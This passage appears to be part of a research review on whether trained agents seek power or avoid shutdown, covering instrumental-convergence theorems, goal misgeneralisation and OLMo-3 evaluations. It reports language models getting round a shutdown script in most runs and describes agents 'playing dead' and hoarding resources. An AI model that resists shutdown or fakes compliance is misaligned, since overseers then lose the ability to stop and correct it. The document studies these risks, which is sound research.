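maximise the recorded reward, subject to never leaving the situations and actions in the data

If the constraint leaves only good policies, the reward hardly matters. This requires recordings with a "positive bias", which is common because people tend to record competent behaviour and stop when something goes wrong. If the recordings mostly show bad behaviour, an agent may behave badly even when trained on the right reward. A broad and varied dataset weakens the constraint, so a wrong reward can do more damage.

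The "survival instinct" comes from the penalty for unfamiliar situations, which is a different mechanism from the one in the instrumental convergence thesis. When every reward is zero, all policies are equally good, so surviving can't be a means to any goal that the reward describes. The agent could be described as having acquired the goal of staying within the data, but then survival is close to being the goal itself.

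If all the recordings instead showed a robot walking to its off switch and staying there for the rest of the episode, a pessimistic learner would stay within the data by shutting down. The theorems, in contrast, predict survival from what the agent could do in the environment, whether or not anyone has recorded it.

The random rewards in this experiment also differ from those in the theorems, which give each state a lasting reward. Li and colleagues drew a new number for every recorded step. If the robot passes through nearly the same position a hundred times, it gets a hundred unrelated rewards that average about 0.5. The learner is therefore trained on something close to a constant reward, with no state that is really worth reaching.

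This could easily mislead anyone who ran the direct test on offline data. Nearly all the agents might survive, which would look like strong confirmation of the theorems, but they might also survive when trained with no reward at all. Li and colleagues recommend training offline agents on wrong rewards as well as the true one, to find out how much of their performance comes from maximising reward. A study of power-seeking would need the same control.

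### Instrumental behaviour during the training of OLMo-3

In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) examined whether reinforcement learning makes instrumental behaviour more common in a language model as training goes on. They studied many stages in the training of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a version of the open model Olmo 3. The rewards came from automatic checks of whether answers to tasks such as mathematics and programming problems were correct, so they were far from random.

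The model went through three stages after its initial training. It first learned to imitate example answers, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally went through reinforcement learning. Alparslan and colleagues gave 16 versions the same 76 test scenarios, which cover behaviours such as evading shutdown, making copies of itself and deceiving people. Another model, GPT-4o, scored each response from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as instrumental behaviour. Some of the results were:

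| Version | Scenarios with instrumental behaviour | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 19 of 76 | 25.0% | 16–36% |
| After paired answers | 29 of 76 | 38.2% | 28–49% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 175 | 26 of 76 | 34.2% | 24–45% |
| Step 200 | 35 of 76 | 46.1% | 34–58% |
| Step 275 | 29 of 76 | 38.2% | 28–49% |
| Step 800 | 17 of 76 | 22.4% | 13–32% |
| Final version | 9 of 76 | 11.8% | 5–20% |

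Alparslan and colleagues summarise this as a rise from 25.0% to 46.1%, then a fall to 11.8%. But more than half of the rise happened before reinforcement learning began. At the peak during reinforcement learning, at step 200, only six more scenarios showed instrumental behaviour than at the start of that stage, and the results immediately before and after were lower. With intervals this wide, that peak could be noise. The later fall is more convincing because it continues over several versions. Compared with the model after imitation, the final version stopped showing instrumental behaviour in 13 scenarios and started in three.

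The abstract and the main text give different p-values for this comparison, but all are below 0.05. The scoring is a bigger source of uncertainty. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on an average of 69% of the responses, with a rate of 88% for the final version but only 55% at step 200, little better than chance. Alparslan and colleagues therefore trust the direction of the change more than the exact rates.

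The wording of the scenarios doesn't seem to explain the fall. Some prompts are almost requests for scheming. In one, the model is told to help organise a climate conference that sceptics might disrupt, and to include steps that people may not immediately notice. Alparslan and colleagues labelled the prompts by tone and found that tone and related features of the framing explained about 15% of the variation in scores. Removing the component of the scores that best predicted a harmful tone left the fall unchanged.

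A limit of 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text) per response could matter more. Reinforcement learning often makes reasoning models write longer answers, and if that happened here, the later versions may have reached the limit before settling on a plan. A judge would then find less instrumental behaviour even if the model's tendencies hadn't changed. Repeating the test with a higher limit could check this.

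Taken at face value, the fall contradicts the simple idea that optimising a model for reward steadily makes it more inclined to seek power. It doesn't contradict the theorems, because they compare many reward functions in the same environment, and OLMo-3 had a single training scheme. Rewarding a model for correct mathematics answers also gives it no obvious reason to acquire resources or to survive beyond the answer. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that such narrow rewards may favour reasoning that solves the task at hand over broader strategies.

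They found a similar fall in the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo-3, from 35.5% after imitation to 22.4% at the end of training. They tested only those two stages, so it is unknown whether the rate also rose in between. The larger model had the higher rate at both stages. Testing models from another developer would help show whether either pattern is specific to OLMo-3.

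## How trained agents behave in situations absent from training

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and tries to collect a coin while dodging monsters and lava. If the coin is always at the far right during training, an agent whose goal is the coin and an agent whose goal is the right-hand end make the same moves and earn the same reward. Even if an agent earns a perfect training score, we have to move the coin to find out which goal it has.

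Shutdown raises the same problem. If an agent never came near an off switch in training, its behaviour during training is as consistent with goals that favour being switched off as with goals that oppose it.

### The training-compatible goal set

Krakovna and Kramar build on this ambiguity in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They divide the states of an environment into those the agent visited in training and those it didn't. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the agent's action in each visited state is optimal. In CoinRun, the set includes functions that reward getting the coin and functions that reward reaching the right-hand end of the level. It also includes many stranger functions, such as one that rewards getting the coin in every training level and jumping into lava in all others.

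In their scenario, the agent arrives in a new state where one action leads to shutdown with certainty. Neither shutdown nor any other state within reach occurred in training. The proof has five steps:

1. Take a compatible reward function for which shutdown is optimal. Shutdown gives its reward, r_off, once, and nothing more arrives afterwards.
2. Pick another state within reach that the agent can keep revisiting, with reward r. Going there is worth at least r × V, where V is the discounted number of visits. If V is above 1, shutdown can be optimal only if r_off is higher than r.
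3. Swap the two rewards. The other state is now worth at least r_off × V and shutdown only r, so shutdown is no longer optimal.
4. Neither state occurred in training, so the swap leaves the training record untouched and the new function is also compatible.
5. If there are n such states, each compatible function that favours shutdown has n different partners that favour avoiding it. This is the orbit argument again, restricted to the states that training never reached.

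At least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. The minimum share is 50% for n = 1, 75% for n = 3 and 90% for n = 9.

The discount rate γ determines which states count towards n. If the agent needs k steps to reach a state and can then stay there, V is γᵏ⁻¹ / (1 − γ). With γ at 0.9, V is 10 for a state one step away and remains above 1 for states up to 22 steps away. With γ at 0.99, the limit is 459 steps.

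The true share of goals for which avoiding shutdown is better can be far above the minimum, because shutdown gives its reward only once. Suppose n is 1, the other state is one step away, γ is 0.9 and both rewards are uniform between 0 and 1. Shutdown is better only if its reward is more than ten times the other, so avoiding shutdown is better for 95% of goals. If the rewards instead range from −1 to 0, avoiding shutdown is better for only 5%.

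The argument needs all of these assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal in training that a reward function can represent, and it acts optimally for that goal in the new situation.
- Training is equally likely to produce any goal in the compatible set.
- The environment has finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative.
- The discount rate is high enough for V to exceed 1 for at least one state.
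- The agent can't get from the new state back to any state it visited in training.
- Shutdown never occurred in training, and the shutdown action always works.

Step 4 also seems to require that the agent couldn't have reached the new states during training. Suppose an agent in the four-cell world, with γ at 0.9, always walks right in training and never visits the switch. Raising the switch's reward from 0.6 to 2 changes none of the rewards the agent received. But going to the switch would now be worth 18.2 and walking right only 8.3, so the agent's training behaviour would no longer be optimal. So if an agent could have shut down during training and didn't, that is some evidence about its goal. CoinRun meets the condition because no path leads from one level to another.

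If rewards can be any real number, the compatible set is infinite, so "equally likely" also needs a definition. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* suggests allowing only a finite number of reward values.

### Whether every compatible goal is equally likely

When Krakovna posted the argument online, Turner objected in a comment that real networks don't learn goals this way. His example was a network that controls a mouse in a maze. In training, the cheese was always in a 5x5 region at the top right. A goal drawn uniformly at random from those compatible with training could reward any square of a new maze, such as the one at the bottom left. Very few such goals would lead the mouse reliably to the cheese or to the top right. Turner had predicted that the mouse would tend to go to the top right and look for cheese there, because training had reinforced both habits, and the network behaved much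 as he expected.

A rough calculation shows how poorly an even draw of goals predicts the mouse's behavior. If a new maze has 100 open squares and 15 of them are in the top-right region, an evenly drawn goal sends a far-sighted mouse there 15% of the time. The chance of this happening in ten such mazes in a row is about six in a billion.

Krakovna accepted that the assumption was strong and might not hold. She replied that the compatible set was meant to predict a tendency to seek power, not the exact goal a network would learn. She also expected the kinds of motives Turner described to lead to some power-seeking, because power-seeking goes along with many things that training reinforces. Turner agreed that the conclusion followed from the assumptions. He still expected instrumental convergence in agents that pursue goals, but he didn't think this argument gave a valid reason to expect it.

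Another commenter defended the use of reward functions, pointing out that a policy can be optimal for some reward function without containing one. Turner answered that one can nearly always find such a function after seeing the behaviour, but that doing so doesn't help predict the behaviour. Krakovna's reply is plausible, but it depends on a claim about what training reinforces, and the theorem doesn't cover that.

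In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad makes a similar objection with the example of an unattended albino snake. Most people who came across one would walk away, even if they had never seen one before, because they have learned not to steal. Under the equal-likelihood assumption, though, the chance of walking away is at most a half, because every goal that favours walking away is matched by an equally likely goal that favours stealing the snake.

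Thorstad argues that networks learn features such as theft and danger and apply them to new cases. An agent that has learned to comply with some shutdown requests may therefore comply with an unfamiliar one. He grants that ordinary training may include too few shutdown requests and that adding more could make systems safer, but the theorem doesn't show this.

Krakovna's reply to Turner answers this objection for an agent whose training rewarded only things that are easier to get by staying switched on, but not for one whose training also rewarded stopping when asked.

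Thorstad also discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown and carried on in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's prompt told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the prompt put compliance above all other instructions. DeepMind's interpretability team eliminated the resistance in three leading models by also telling them how to shut down.

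The models may have met similar situations in training, so this isn't a clean test. But if each new prompt were an unseen state with its own unrelated rewards, there would be no reason for clearer instructions to increase compliance so consistently. The high rates of shutdown avoidance under the original prompt also fit the idea that models carry over what they have learned. They had learned to finish tasks, and here that meant getting round the shutdown script.

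### The first demonstrations

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent behaves competently in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one rewarded in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on CoinRun levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin placed at random. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

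Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated this experiment in *CoinRun* as part of a company's test of its own product. Their standard agent picked up the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, compared with 55.50% for a program that only made random rightward moves, so the agent was mostly running into coins by accident.

The company's proprietary method used images from new levels to work out two candidate reward functions, one for collecting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. The original 200 million steps of training had not established which one was intended. A person chose the coin, and after further training on that basis, the agent collected it in 71.70% of levels.

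The CoinRun agents are also evidence against the idea that training selects a single reward function. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest just in front of the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers let agents pass through the wall, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times. The critic seemed to treat reaching the wall as rewarding, while the actor seemed to aim only to move right.

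In another game, an agent collects keys and uses each one to open a chest. Only opening chests earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it even spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the pictures of keys in its own inventory.

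Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found something similar in a gridworld with monsters. The agent gained 1 reward for each apple and lost 1 whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which earned no reward themselves but could each destroy one monster. The main agent trained on 25-step episodes in which monsters were nearly always present.

In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, and it gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. Its behaviour fell between the best policy and always preferring shields to apples. Training on 100-step episodes fixed this, because the agent then had some experience of a world without monsters.

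Keys and shields are both resources, and both agents kept gathering them after they stopped being useful. An optimal agent would have left the spare keys alone, so trained agents can collect more resources than the theorems about optimal policies suggest.

An agent's own progress can also put it in new situations. In another gridworld from Shah and colleagues, the agent received rewards for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left. At first the agent chopped so badly that any improvement increased its reward. Once it was competent, it cleared nearly all the trees and received almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. An agent that has only just become able to disable its off switch would be in a similar position, since its earlier training couldn't have covered that choice.

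### How much training it takes to separate two goals

In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced goal misgeneralization by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) used three gridworlds in which a mouse looks for cheese or opens chests. They varied the share of training levels in which the intended goal and a substitute, such as running to the top-left corner, required different behaviour. In two of the gridworlds, ordinary training kept producing the wrong goal until this share reached about 10%, while in the third, 1% was enough.

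Training may still produce a mouse that always runs to the corner, even if the cheese is elsewhere in a few levels. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels, and the total reward in each level lies between 0 and 1. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score can end with this policy.

In this example, the training-compatible goal set excludes "run to the corner" because that goal isn't optimal in the levels where the cheese is elsewhere. Yet agents learned goals of this kind. The set can therefore omit goals that real training produces and include a vast number that training would almost never produce.

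Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested training that concentrates on levels with high regret, the gap between the best possible score and the agent's own. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret when the cheese is far from the corner, so it gets more practice on those levels. The most advanced version, which was given the best possible score for each level, was robust even when the useful levels made up only 0.001% of those available. When the best scores were estimated instead, the same method did worse than ordinary training on the keys and chests. Using this approach for shutdown would require generating shutdown situations in training and rewarding the right response to them.

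### Which goals networks favour

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour influenced its choice more than shape did.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents in situations absent from training on a much larger scale. Their main analysis covers 108 agents that learned to find objects in mazes, where each object had one of three colours and one of four shapes. Twelve agents had a single target throughout training, and the other 96 trained in two stages, with a target in each. Brown and Young tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, including some with a colour or shape that no agent had met in training, and recorded which object it reached first.

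These agents had never had to choose between two objects, so they could easily have chosen erratically. Instead, each behaved roughly as if it gave every object a score and chose according to this formula:

P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

An option that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being chosen over it. Scores fitted to three quarters of the data correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. If each position in each new maze had its own independent reward, the scores would predict choices no better than chance.

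The scores also depended on what the agents had learned before. Agents preferred objects that resembled their training target, and shape usually mattered more than colour. After the second stage, they still valued features of the first target, even if the second target lacked them. If the two targets shared a feature, the agents came to value it more and learned less about the second target's new features.

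Brown and Young could predict much of this from the training history alone. They fitted a model with 57 parameters to a larger set of 298 agents. In the model, training on one target raises the value of other objects according to their similarity to it. Even when they fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, it predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order seems to matter less than which targets the agent trained on.

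The preference for shape contradicts the earlier result with the yellow gem, so it probably depends on the network and the objects. Brown and Young used one type of network and one learning algorithm, and they trained each agent only once. Still, both experiments show that networks generalize systematically from their training, which a uniform random draw from the compatible set would not produce.

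None of these mazes contained an off switch. If similarity also determines how agents value shutdown, their behaviour will depend on what shutdown resembles. An agent that lost reward whenever a game-over screen appeared would probably avoid an unfamiliar off switch that produced a similar screen. An agent that earned reward for reaching a "task complete" screen might shut down willingly if the shutdown screen looked like that one. The number of other reachable states, which determines the share n/(n + 1), might hardly matter.

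### When an agent that accepts shutdown keeps doing so

The theorem about compatible goals concerns an agent in a wholly unfamiliar part of its environment. Developers often face a milder change, where an agent that accepted shutdown in testing will be deployed somewhere slightly different. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) prove in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* that small changes preserve this acceptance in two cases, and give an example where an arbitrarily small change destroys it.

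In one stable case, the agent is close to optimal for a known reward function. It might accept shutdown because, for example, it loses reward at every step until then. Suppose every policy within some margin ε of the optimal value reaches shutdown in at most N steps on average. In a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of the optimal value then reaches shutdown in at most N + 1 steps on average. Two environments count as similar if their states give similar rewards and lead to similar further states with similar probabilities.

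The guarantee requires that no other state closely resembles shutdown. Suppose shutdown gives no reward and the agent can never leave it. If a look-alike state replaces shutdown, giving almost no reward and letting the agent leave with a probability of 1 in 1,000 at each step, the agent enters it just as it would have entered shutdown, stays for about 1,000 steps and then resumes acting. Lowering the probability of leaving can make the two environments arbitrarily similar, but the agent still never shuts down permanently.

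Gunter and colleagues call this "playing dead" and compare it to the behaviour of digital organisms in evolution experiments. They also describe it as deceptive, but in their formal example the change makes every path to shutdown lead to the look-alike instead, so the agent cannot shut down properly. The example could equally describe an off switch that has stopped working without anyone noticing.

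The theorem also requires knowing which reward function the agent is close to optimising. It therefore can't protect against a misgeneralised goal, because the developers would be applying it to the wrong reward function.

The other stable case avoids this problem because it doesn't involve a reward function at all. It concerns a fixed policy whose choices change smoothly as its inputs change, such as a language model that no longer learns. The states include the model's internal representations of its inputs, so a slightly reworded request moves the state a short distance. Gunter and colleagues prove that the probability of eventually shutting down can't drop suddenly. For small enough changes, the drop is at most the size of the change multiplied by

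1/(1 − λ) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ)) × the number of shutdown states

where λ measures how slowly the agent reaches shutdown. For example, λ is 0.9 if the agent has a 10% chance of shutting down at every step. The size of the change combines how far the states move with how much the transition probabilities change.

With one shutdown state and λ = 0.9, the multiplier is 110, so a change of size 0.001 could lower the probability of shutdown by up to 11 percentage points. If the agent has a 1% chance of shutting down at each step, the multiplier is 10,100, and the bound for the same change exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the changes their theorems allow may be too small to be useful in practice.

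The definition of safety is also lenient, because it requires only that the agent shut down eventually. An agent could resist for a long time, do damage and still count as safe. Adding a one-in-a-million chance of shutdown to every step would make any agent safe by the definition used for near-optimal policies, even though shutdown could take up to a million steps on average.

For language models, the guarantee may also weaken as the models improve. A more capable model is better at distinguishing tests from real use, so its internal representations of the two are likely to be further apart, making the shift from testing to deployment larger. However, developers can measure this distance directly to see whether it is growing.
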